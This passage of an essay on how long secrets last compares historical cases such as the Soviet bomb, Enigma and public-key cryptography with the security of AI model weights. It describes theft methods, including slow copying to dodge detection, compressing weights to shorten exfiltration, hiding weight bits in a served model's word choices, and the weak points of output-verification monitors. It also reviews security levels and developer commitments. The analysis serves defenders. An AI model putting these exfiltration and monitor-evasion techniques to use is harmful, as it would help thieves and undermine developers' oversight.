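The same sensitivity can also hurt the defender. If the detection rate in Lohn's example is 2.5% instead of 5%, about 70 of the 100,000 attackers can expect to get through, and a breach is practically certain. A company is unlikely to know its chance of detecting a foreign intelligence service to within a factor of two. Lohn's model is pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores that a repair made after one intrusion may shut out other attackers. He presents it as a simplification that helps defenders see where effort is worthwhile, and it is more useful for that than for predicting how long any particular secret will last.

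### Losses that nobody notices

All these calculations need an estimate of how often secrets leak, but owners can count only the leaks they discover. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the theft can go unnoticed. Aitel (2004) used this to attack Swire's comparison between physical and computer security, asking "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and then whether Swire would know if someone had stolen his chair.

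If owners discover only half of all thefts, a true risk of 5% a year looks like 2.5%, and the half-life seems to be 27 years instead of 13.5. An owner who believes a secret is safe has no reason to prepare for its misuse, and may keep relying on a defence that has already failed.

Even a record with no thefts would so far be weak evidence that weights are secure. Suppose three developers have each guarded their weights for four years, would certainly have noticed a theft, and have seen none. If the true risk were 10% a year for each developer, there would still be a 28% chance that all three got through the four years without a theft. Bengio and colleagues reported no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, which is therefore compatible with a risk that would make a leak within ten years more likely than not.

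### A theft that takes time

Repetition can also work against the attacker. A thief who copies weights out slowly to avoid attention may need weeks or months. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an intruder who has already broken in and found the weights in readable form. If the defender has a chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, and the copying takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability:

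> (1 − p)ᵀ

The same formula that gives a secret's chance of surviving also gives the thief's chance of going undetected. The defender now needs only one lucky day, which is the advantage Miotti said attackers have. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds 37% of the time. If the thief can make the file 16 times smaller, the copying takes just over six days and succeeds 94% of the time.

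Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress a model. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work quickly and well straight away. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

Their best result comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight, retrained it, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. Its score fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, so the ability must have come from the compressed weights, not the retraining. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. Even after retraining, the compressed model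 was noticeably worse than the original at predicting ordinary text, which MMLU doesn't measure.

Compression did more damage to a larger model, with 7 billion weights. At about 1.5 bits per weight its score dropped from 70.5% to 48.5%, and at 3 bits it was 65.5%. Brown and colleagues retrained this model on a twentieth as much text as the small one, so more retraining might have closed part of the gap. They suggest that still larger models may be easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. But for that model they measured only how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not whether it could still answer questions.

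These models are far smaller than a leading one such as Kimi K3, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a damaged copy could still carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws. Compression may also shrink the file less in practice, because developers often compress their models already. Kimi K3's published file uses about four bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would make it only three and a half times smaller. In the example above, that would raise the thief's chance from 37% to about 75%, not 94%.

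The benefit of compression also depends on how likely the defender is to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assume only a 0.1% chance of detection each day, because a careful thief would keep it low. At that rate, a 100-day theft already succeeds 90% of the time, so compression adds little, but it makes a large difference when the theft would otherwise take years. Their figures for a model about the size of GPT-4, on a service that sends out only text, imply a copying time of some 6,000 days and almost no chance of success. With 32-fold compression, the time falls to about 190 days and the chance of success rises to 83%. However, they assume the same daily chance of detection no matter how much data the thief sends, and a thief who sends data faster would probably be easier to detect.

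Brown and colleagues also tried a defence much like Swire's idea of moving the pits. The server periodically changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. They found that an attacker could easily undo the change for one layer of a small model, but recovering a whole model seemed much harder. Another of their defences hides a signature in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. The signature could reveal a theft if the owner examined the stolen model, but it wouldn't prevent one. It survived a little further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

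Detecting a theft stops that attempt, but the thief may come back. If each 100-day attempt has a 37% chance of success, the thief has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If the developer learns enough from each intrusion to double its daily chance of noticing the next, that falls to 46%. Most of the 46% comes from the first attempt, before the developer has had an intrusion to learn from.

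## How long have military and cryptographic secrets lasted?

Those calculations use made-up yearly risks. Real secrets have lasted from a few months to several decades, so both sides of the dispute can find examples. Sceptics cite a US task force that in 1970 thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years. Defenders of secrecy can point out that Germany never discovered during the Second World War that the Allies were reading its Enigma cipher, and that most of the public first heard about it in 1974.

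### The five-year estimate

The task force belonged to the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology. The Pentagon's head of research had asked how long potential enemies were likely to remain ignorant of classified information. The nine members, all scientists or engineers, answered that one "may guess" that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. They added that nobody should rely on the secrecy of vital information for more than one year.

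Secrets can last five years on average even if most are lost sooner, because a few long-lived ones raise the average. If the risk is the same every year, an average life of five years means a risk of 20% a year. Four in five such secrets survive the first year, but only about a third survive five years. An owner who can't accept a one-in-five chance of loss shouldn't rely on such a secret for even a year.

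These figures are the members' informed guess, not a count of cases, and they combine theft, leaks and independent discovery. The members mention that the Soviet Union quickly learned about the wartime bomb project, and that Britain and China soon had hydrogen bombs. They also wanted the Pentagon to classify up to 90% less technical information, and their argument was stronger if secrets were short-lived.

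The task force's advice on what to keep secret is more useful. Its members thought secrecy worked best close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques, and worst for research, which a competent group can repeat once it decides to. Model weights are more like the drawings and algorithmic insights more like the research, so the task force's reasoning supports guarding weights closely and being more relaxed about methods. The members also warned that any lead would be "transitory unless each advance is followed by another."

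Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, presents this estimate alongside others in *Security Classification of Information*, which FAS hosts online. In 1948, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, said the idea that no secret lasts "flies in the face of the facts." His example was a method of detecting submarines that had taken the United States years to develop and had stayed secret when it mattered. John Foster, the head of research who received the task force's report, said in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for the number of years.

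Quist tries to estimate the risk of a leak from the number of people who know a secret. The chance that one of them is a spy grows in proportion to that number. The chance that someone overhears them talking seems to grow with the square of that number, because the number of possible conversations grows that way too. He suspects that colleagues talking in insecure places are a major source of leaks.

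He also points out that good security can't extend a technical lead indefinitely. Even if nobody leaks or steals the secret, the lead ends when a rival makes the same discovery.

### Swire's declining half-life

*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (Swire, 2015) argued that government secrets had become harder to keep. US agencies must declassify most documents after 25 years, a rule that assumes they can keep secrets for decades. In a preview of the paper for Just Security, Swire asked what would change if important secrets often came out within months or a few years.

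The first of his three reasons for the decline is computing. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg struggled to find a newspaper that would print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, whereas WikiLeaks can put any number of files online by itself. People can also piece secrets together from scattered observations, as amateur astronomers do when they track spy satellites.

Swire's second reason is that intelligence agencies now depend on technologists, many of them contractors who change jobs often and feel little loyalty to the agency. Some list the names of classified programmes on their LinkedIn profiles. When Swire served on the group that reviewed US surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, nobody he met in the intelligence community called Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90% of its employees would.

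The third is a change in how agencies spy. During the Cold War they mostly listened from outside Soviet territory, which gave the target no sign of the spying. Now they break into the same types of computers and phones that ordinary citizens use. The target can notice a break-in, and insiders have a new reason to leak because the methods also work against the public.

Swire's argument is plausible, but he supports it with examples and doesn't measure a half-life for either period. The argument also applies only partly to AI. An employee who objects to mass surveillance has a reason to tell the public about it, but thinking a model is dangerous gives an employee no such reason to publish its weights. Staff who change jobs are a bigger threat to algorithmic insights than to weights, because they take the insights with them in their heads. Swire's third reason helps developers, since a foreign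 agency that steals weights over a network also risks leaving traces.

### The loss of the atomic secret

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The basic idea behind the atomic bomb was never secret. Physicists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, before the war, and the news spread quickly. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian says that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated by 1941 that ten kilograms of material would be enough for a bomb. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. Peierls used it too, for the calculation that led Britain to start its own project.

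Secrecy itself gave the Soviets a clue. A young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. Soviet intelligence had already heard about the plans for a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project formally began, according to the US Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI).

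In October 1941 a spy sent Moscow the British report that explained why an atomic bomb was feasible. Nobody there acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small research project a year later, but the Soviet Union did little with this part of the secret for nearly four years, until Stalin made the bomb his top priority after Hiroshima.

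At least four spies worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb: Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. The first three didn't know about one another, and the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified Seborer only in 2019. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that security officers opened letters and listened to telephone calls but didn't catch a single spy there. The United States identified Fuchs only after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and he confessed in January 1950.

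The same security worked against Germany and Japan, which heard rumours but never got a spy into the Manhattan Project. OSTI attributes the Soviet success largely to sympathy for communism. Most of the Soviet spies volunteered, and few did it for money. How secure the project was therefore depended on which country was spying on it.

### What spying saved

Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested in July 1945. Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, told Holloway that he and his superior, Igor Kurchatov, copied it because they were under pressure to finish quickly. Fuchs also warned them that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which rules out the simplest kind of bomb. The Soviets had no plutonium at the time, so they couldn't have measured this themselves.

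OSTI estimates that spying saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months, and the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says a year or two. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is hard to estimate, because the Soviets didn't fully trust the information and redid the work. Kurchatov also had to hide where the information came from, even from his own scientists. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he presented ideas as his own suggestions in meetings and seminars, and gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. If the estimates are right, perfect security would have delayed the Soviet test from 1949 to 1950 or 1951.

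The stolen design didn't supply any uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known supply. Shortly after the war in Europe ended, Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, which is comparable to estimates of the time saved by all the spying.

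By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium. Kurchatov first planned to have a bomb ready in 1947. He missed that date by two years even though he had the design, partly because his engineers had to shut down their first plutonium reactor for a year. They had no highly enriched uranium, the other material for a bomb, until 1951.

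Stolen information helped even less with the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs passed on early American ideas that turned out to be wrong. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Soviet scientists worked on a version of them until early 1954, when they found the principle that American physicists had found in the spring of 1951. Fuchs had given them an important part of the answer, but they missed its significance, as the Americans had at first. Someone who steals unfinished research may also get its mistakes, whereas a stolen model's weights already work.

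The Americans expected their monopoly to last much longer. Groves told Congress in 1945 that another country would need between five and 20 years. In December 1947, CIA analysts doubted that the Soviets could have a bomb before 1953. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer in 1946, when they estimated five years. Seitz later chaired the task force that guessed five years for secrets in general.

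Gordin notes that people with the most access to secret information tended to give the longest estimates of the time the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb. Someone who holds a secret may know how hard the work was and still misjudge how badly someone else wants to repeat it. Groves, for example, was right that uranium and heavy industry would be the main obstacles, but he didn't foresee how much Stalin would take from a ruined civilian economy to overcome them.

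### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know how easily an unspecified "Nth" country could become a nuclear power. The National Security Archive (2025) has published newly released documents about it.

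The three could use Livermore's computers, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would give anything away. They chose an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. A Hiroshima-type uranium bomb would have been quicker to design, but they found implosion more interesting and thought it had more potential. By the end of 1966, after three person-years of work, they had a final design.

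It isn't certain that the bomb would have worked well. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed to a critique by two Livermore scientists. Their calculations, made with better software, disagreed with the young physicists' figures, and they thought confidence in the bomb's predicted explosive power was unwarranted. Wellerstein himself guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

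The documents from 2025 are more favourable. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told officials that the experiment was a success, and a State Department official wrote of "a workable nuclear weapons design." Dobson remembered Frank telling him that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Censors have removed the technical details, so outsiders can't check these claims. The bomb would most likely have exploded, though perhaps with much less force than its designers expected. Even that would show that secrecy no longer protected the basic design.

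Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the three knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were also unusually able, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine, although the basic ideas behind nuclear weapons are widely known.

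Nuclear weapons have been hard to build mainly because the materials are hard to get. In the Nth Country Experiment, three people could produce the design, but making the plutonium would have required a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants. The experiment estimated that these would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, in 1960s money, and would need several hundred staff and 100 tons of uranium. The National Security Archive still considers access to such materials the greatest barrier. According to Gordin, no country has built its first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, even though all later countries knew that it could be done.

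Practical skill is a second barrier. Frank argued that stolen blueprints can convey some basic facts, but understanding is much harder to transfer. Engineers learn from experience how to shape an explosive charge to produce the right blast wave. Politics is also a barrier. Countries such as Germany and Japan have the industry to build a bomb but rely on American protection, and nearly every country without nuclear weapons has signed a treaty promising not to acquire them.

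Secrecy has probably made a bomb more expensive for other countries and delayed them, which is what generals like Groves wanted from it. It can do both even if every country could eventually build one. In the 1940s many scientists argued that the only real secret was that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Wellerstein replies that this treats a permanent monopoly as the goal, when the generals' aim was more modest.

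### Is computing power the new bottleneck?

Computing power similarly limits who can train a leading AI model, because few companies can make the specialised chips. A stolen algorithmic insight is much like the description Kurchatov had from Fuchs, in that it saves time only for those who have the industry to use it.

Stealing weights is more like stealing plutonium than stealing a bomb design, because the thief gets the finished product without having to build the industry that makes it. Unlike with plutonium, the thief can also copy weights as often as it likes. The small number of nuclear powers is therefore no reason to expect that only a few groups would end up with stolen weights.

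The bottleneck in training is also likely to ease faster than the one in bomb-making. The amount of plutonium in a bomb hasn't fallen much since 1945, but better techniques keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. If that requirement kept halving every eight months for four years, the length of the American atomic monopoly, it would fall 64-fold. Training a model like Grok 4 would then cost less than $8 million instead of about $490 million, even if chips got no cheaper. The trend may slow, and the newest models will keep using more chips than small groups can afford. But a chip shortage would protect the leading developers' advantage for longer than it would stop others from matching any particular capability.

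Groves's policy of denying rivals uranium assumed that uranium was rare. It seemed rare because few people had looked for it. Once governments wanted it, prospectors found plenty, including large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Denying chips to a rival could similarly delay that rival, but also push it to develop its own supply.

### Cryptographic methods that people found twice

In traditional cryptography, the sender and receiver must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. Most secure connections on the internet now depend on public-key cryptography.

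James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described the possibility of public-key encryption in secret papers in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, with a method very similar to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. Cocks's method was essentially the same as RSA, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, and came four years earlier, according to The Aperiodical.

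GCHQ didn't reveal any of this until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports Diffie accepted that the agency's staff had made the discovery in parallel. GCHQ had the idea to itself for six years, and the two practical methods for about four and two years. Only the fact that GCHQ had been first, which was of little use to anyone else, stayed secret for 27 years, from 1970 to 1997.

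GCHQ seems to have lost this lead without a security failure. Nothing suggests that the American researchers had heard about its work. They worked on the same problem because computer networks were making it important, and they solved it within a few years.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. In this attack on ciphers, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that turn up more often than chance would produce give clues to the key. IBM's researchers and the National Security Agency knew the technique by 1974, while IBM was designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. IBM built the cipher to resist the attack but agreed not to explain its design choices, since the technique also worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around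 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier work in 1994.

That secret lasted about 16 years, even though the cipher's design was public and cryptographers studied the tables that IBM had chosen. The tables' odd structure was partly a defence against an attack that outsiders didn't yet know about, but many suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. The two cases suggest that a good idea can remain exclusive for a few years or for more than a decade, and that its owner can't predict which.

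### Secrets that lasted for decades

Polish mathematicians first broke the German army's Enigma machine in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. By the end of the war, around 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. Germany kept using Enigma until its defeat, and the codebreaking became widely known only when a former intelligence officer published a memoir in 1974. By Quist's reasoning, a secret with so many holders should have leaked quickly.

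The British used the information with great care. Before attacking a ship they had located through Enigma, they often sent a plane to fly over it, so that the Germans would blame the plane. The Germans investigated suspicious losses several times and concluded that the cipher was sound. Even so, the secret could easily lose its value. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies couldn't read their messages for most of that year.

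The Soviet Union learned the secret during the war. John Cairncross, one of its British spies, worked at Bletchley Park and passed decrypted German messages to Moscow. The Soviets had no reason to tell Germany or the public. For many years, the US government also kept the public from learning the details of how it had detected the first Soviet atomic test, but the Soviets learned them from spies at the British embassy, according to the National Security Archive.

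| Secret | Who did not have it | How long that lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build an atomic bomb | Soviet Union | Four years, 1945 to 1949 | Spying and a huge industrial effort |
| The principle of the modern hydrogen bomb | Soviet Union | Three years, 1951 to 1954 | Rediscovery |
| The idea of public-key cryptography | Outside researchers | Six years, 1970 to 1976 | Rediscovery |
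| Differential cryptanalysis | Outside researchers | About 16 years, 1974 to 1990 | Rediscovery |
| The wartime reading of Enigma | Germany | The whole war | Germany's defeat |
| The wartime reading of Enigma | The general public | Until 1974 | A memoir |

Several things helped the British keep secret that they were reading Enigma. Germany didn't know there was a secret to look for, the British could use what they learned without revealing how they got it, and most of the people who knew the secret wanted the same side to win. Khariton's role in the Soviet bomb also stayed secret until the 1980s. As with Enigma, few outsiders could have come across this fact by chance, and nobody could have discovered it in a laboratory.

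A commercial AI model has few of these advantages. Its developer advertises what it can do, many rivals want the same thing, and anyone with enough chips can try to build an equivalent. A model that its developer used only internally and never announced would be closer to Enigma. Even then, rivals might notice the developer's silence, as Flerov noticed that physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

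How long information has been classified is a poor guide to how long it has stayed secret. Quist notes that some information on nuclear weapon design had stayed classified for more than 40 years. By then, several countries had built nuclear weapons without authorized access to it.

### The secrets missing from the record

Historians can study a secret only after somebody reveals it, so their examples, like the famous broken ciphers, are not a fair sample.

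The law professor Mark Fenster argues in *The Implausibility of Secrecy* (2014) that many of the US government's deepest secrets eventually come out, and that strong precautions often only delay this. One of his examples is the NSA's warrantless wiretapping programme, which began in October 2001. The New York Times revealed it in 2005, a year after learning of it. But such examples can't show how many equally deep secrets have never come out.

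The distortion can be large. Suppose a government has 100 secrets and each has a 5% chance of leaking every year. After ten years about 40 have leaked, and those 40 lasted about five years on average. A historian who studied only them might conclude that secrets typically last five years, as the task force guessed. The true average is 20 years, and the historian's estimate is too low because it leaves out the 60 or so secrets that haven't leaked yet.

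Undetected thefts, on the other hand, make secrecy look more effective than it was. If Fuchs had never confessed and American codebreakers had not read Soviet cables, historians might have credited the Soviet bomb entirely to Soviet physicists and counted Los Alamos as a security success.

To correct for both errors, researchers would need a complete list of secrets, including those not yet exposed, and a reliable way to learn who else knew them. Governments and companies have obvious reasons not to provide this. Researchers have come closest with zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, because they could study a private collection that included some flaws that were still secret.

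## Can model weights be protected from theft for years?

Leading AI models have been worth stealing for only a few years, too short a time to measure how long their weights stay secret. Security specialists instead list the ways a thief could get in, judge which attackers could use each one, and work out what would stop them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) did this, and AI companies and researchers have since adopted much of its vocabulary.

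### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are routine, such as tricking an employee out of a password or attacking a computer that runs outdated software. Others take more effort, such as bribing an engineer, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up the faint signals that electronics give off, or staging an armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap, and a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full control of a device.

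A defense against one method of theft often does nothing against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a bribed administrator or a forgotten backup copy.

The researchers sort attackers into five classes by skill and resources and define a security level for each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
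|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target | Two-step login, regular software updates | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the model without copying it, approval by several people for sensitive actions | Two |
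| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside connection, supervision of everyone who enters, hardware only from extremely reliable suppliers | Eight |

The most capable states can run more than 100 ordinary operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants the developer's model compared with other things it could steal.

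The levels specify the attacker but not a time period, and they are vague about the attacker's chance of success. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. If "most" means four out of five, the chance that at least one of five such operations succeeds is 67%. RAND's feasibility estimates for each method also describe a single operation.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Because they disagreed so widely, the scale is more useful as a list of precautions than as a forecast. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

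### What SL5 would take

A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft of the requirements. It starts with the work that takes longest: constructing buildings, getting security features into new chips, and recruiting and vetting staff. A company that does this work in advance should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

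The assumed attack is comparable to the work of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attackers can work for years, spend up to a billion dollars, and use access to other people's systems that their government has built up over decades.

To counter this, Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the internet. The weights are kept in "enclaves", each within a single building. The enclaves run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. The rooms have no windows, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. At least two cleared people must be present at all times. Large amounts of data can leave an enclave only on encrypted drives that somebody carries out.

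Such a network can't serve the public, so it avoids the problem of constant public use. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its models for its own AI research and gains more from that than from selling access. If the company also sold the same model over the internet, it would need a second copy somewhere less secure, and a thief would target that copy. RAND similarly found that more research was needed before anyone could run a public service at SL5.

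The draft leaves some large questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand attacks by a leading state, and if they don't, a company may be unable to train one model across several data centres. No one has a reliable way to detect training data that an enemy has doctored to sabotage a model.

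*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, says that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo, who was also first author of RAND's study, has proposed that the US government work with industry to build highly secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

Being able to switch to SL5 in six months helps only if the company recognises a dangerous model six months before it needs the protection. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive too late for the first models that can automate AI research. Switching also cannot recover anything a spy has already copied. Nevo suggests small prototype facilities that could protect a model in an emergency, when its developer discovers its importance only after training it.

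### What developers promise

Anthropic has published unusually specific commitments. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 protections it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company committed to being highly protected against most attempts at theft by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded state programmes that target it specifically.

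Anthropic also excluded some of its own staff from the promise. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the exception previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Earlier in the month that the protections took effect, the company widened it to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The promise therefore covers an angry employee who tries something simple, but not a skilled one or a recruit of a foreign intelligence service.

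The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic depends on data centres run by these companies, so their staff could get much closer to the weights than an ordinary competitor could. The objection matters even if none of them plans to spy on Anthropic, because a company that promises to withstand corporate spies has to explain how it would withstand spies from the companies that run its data centres.

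In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections whatever other developers do. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons or dramatically speed up AI research. But the company says it can't commit to this unless its competitors do the same, because a careful developer that stopped to improve its security would let less careful ones take the lead.

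Earlier versions of the RSP were stricter and committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic recommends that the industry have SL4 once this threshold is met. Its own plan doesn't promise SL4, but does promise ambitious security research and thorough monitoring of its AI development.

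Other developers had promised less when Nevo compared their policies as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned SL2, which would not stop criminal syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have tightened their plans since, and any company may be more secure than it promises. Still, none of these commitments covers a determined attack by a leading intelligence service, the attacker Zuckerberg had in mind.

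### Fewer copies and slower exits

The simplest defence is to have fewer copies of the weights and fewer people with access to them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by letting researchers query, adjust and study a model through software that never gives them the weights file. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to make direct access temporary and to require a stated reason, a physical security key and a colleague's approval. It also planned to plant fake model weights that would trigger an alarm if an intruder touched them. These measures leave fewer people to watch, but someone still has to maintain the software and the machines it runs on.

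Model weights are large, so limiting outgoing data slows their theft. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that even an intruder who controls all the software can't raise it. Such a limit works even if nobody notices the theft, whereas most other defences against slow theft depend on somebody noticing in time.

The limit also restricts legitimate use. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take five years to copy out at about 10 kilobytes per second. That rate allows some 1,600 words of plain text per second, enough for about 30 AI agents writing 50 words a second each. A company with thousands of AI agents doing research would need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and sending out only results, without the long reasoning that produced them. Ordinary text compression would also help.

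RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits are probably most practical for a model that the company uses internally, because a popular public service has to send out vastly more text. They can't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, and they do little to protect algorithmic insights, which may fit in a single message.

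### Checking what leaves

A public AI service has to send answers to its users, and an intruder who controls its servers can hide pieces of the weights in those answers. For example, the intruder could make the model write "large" for a 1 and "big" for a 0. Each answer would read normally, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the answers and reassemble the weights.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it calculates the probability of every possible choice, and the software then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same question and seed should produce the same answer, so a second run will usually reveal if an intruder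 has changed "big" to "large".

In their system, the service records every question, answer and seed. A separate, well-protected machine then repeats a random sample of the calculations and compares the results. To save time, it can check all the tokens in an answer at once instead of regenerating them one by one.

But honest runs don't always match, because computers round numbers and the order in which a chip adds them can change with the number of customers it is serving. This occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each token is to result from honest rounding, and flag those that are too unlikely. A thief can still hide information in the few choices that look like rounding differences.

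In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A terabyte of plain English is around 170 billion words, so the example assumes a thief who controls all the output of a very large service. With less output, the theft would take longer. Compressing the weights 16-fold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, would cut the 200 days to less than two weeks.

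The method also requires that the intruder cannot reach the checking machine or the records, and cannot predict which answers the machine will check. There must be no other way to get the weights out, such as a message hidden in the timing of replies, a developer's laptop, or a stolen server. Rinberg and colleagues state these conditions. An attacker of the SL5 class would target these weak points, so the method is better seen as one layer of defense among several.

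False alarms could also be a burden. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For every million items checked, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100. A security team could properly investigate only the smaller number.

### Chips, staff and outside testers

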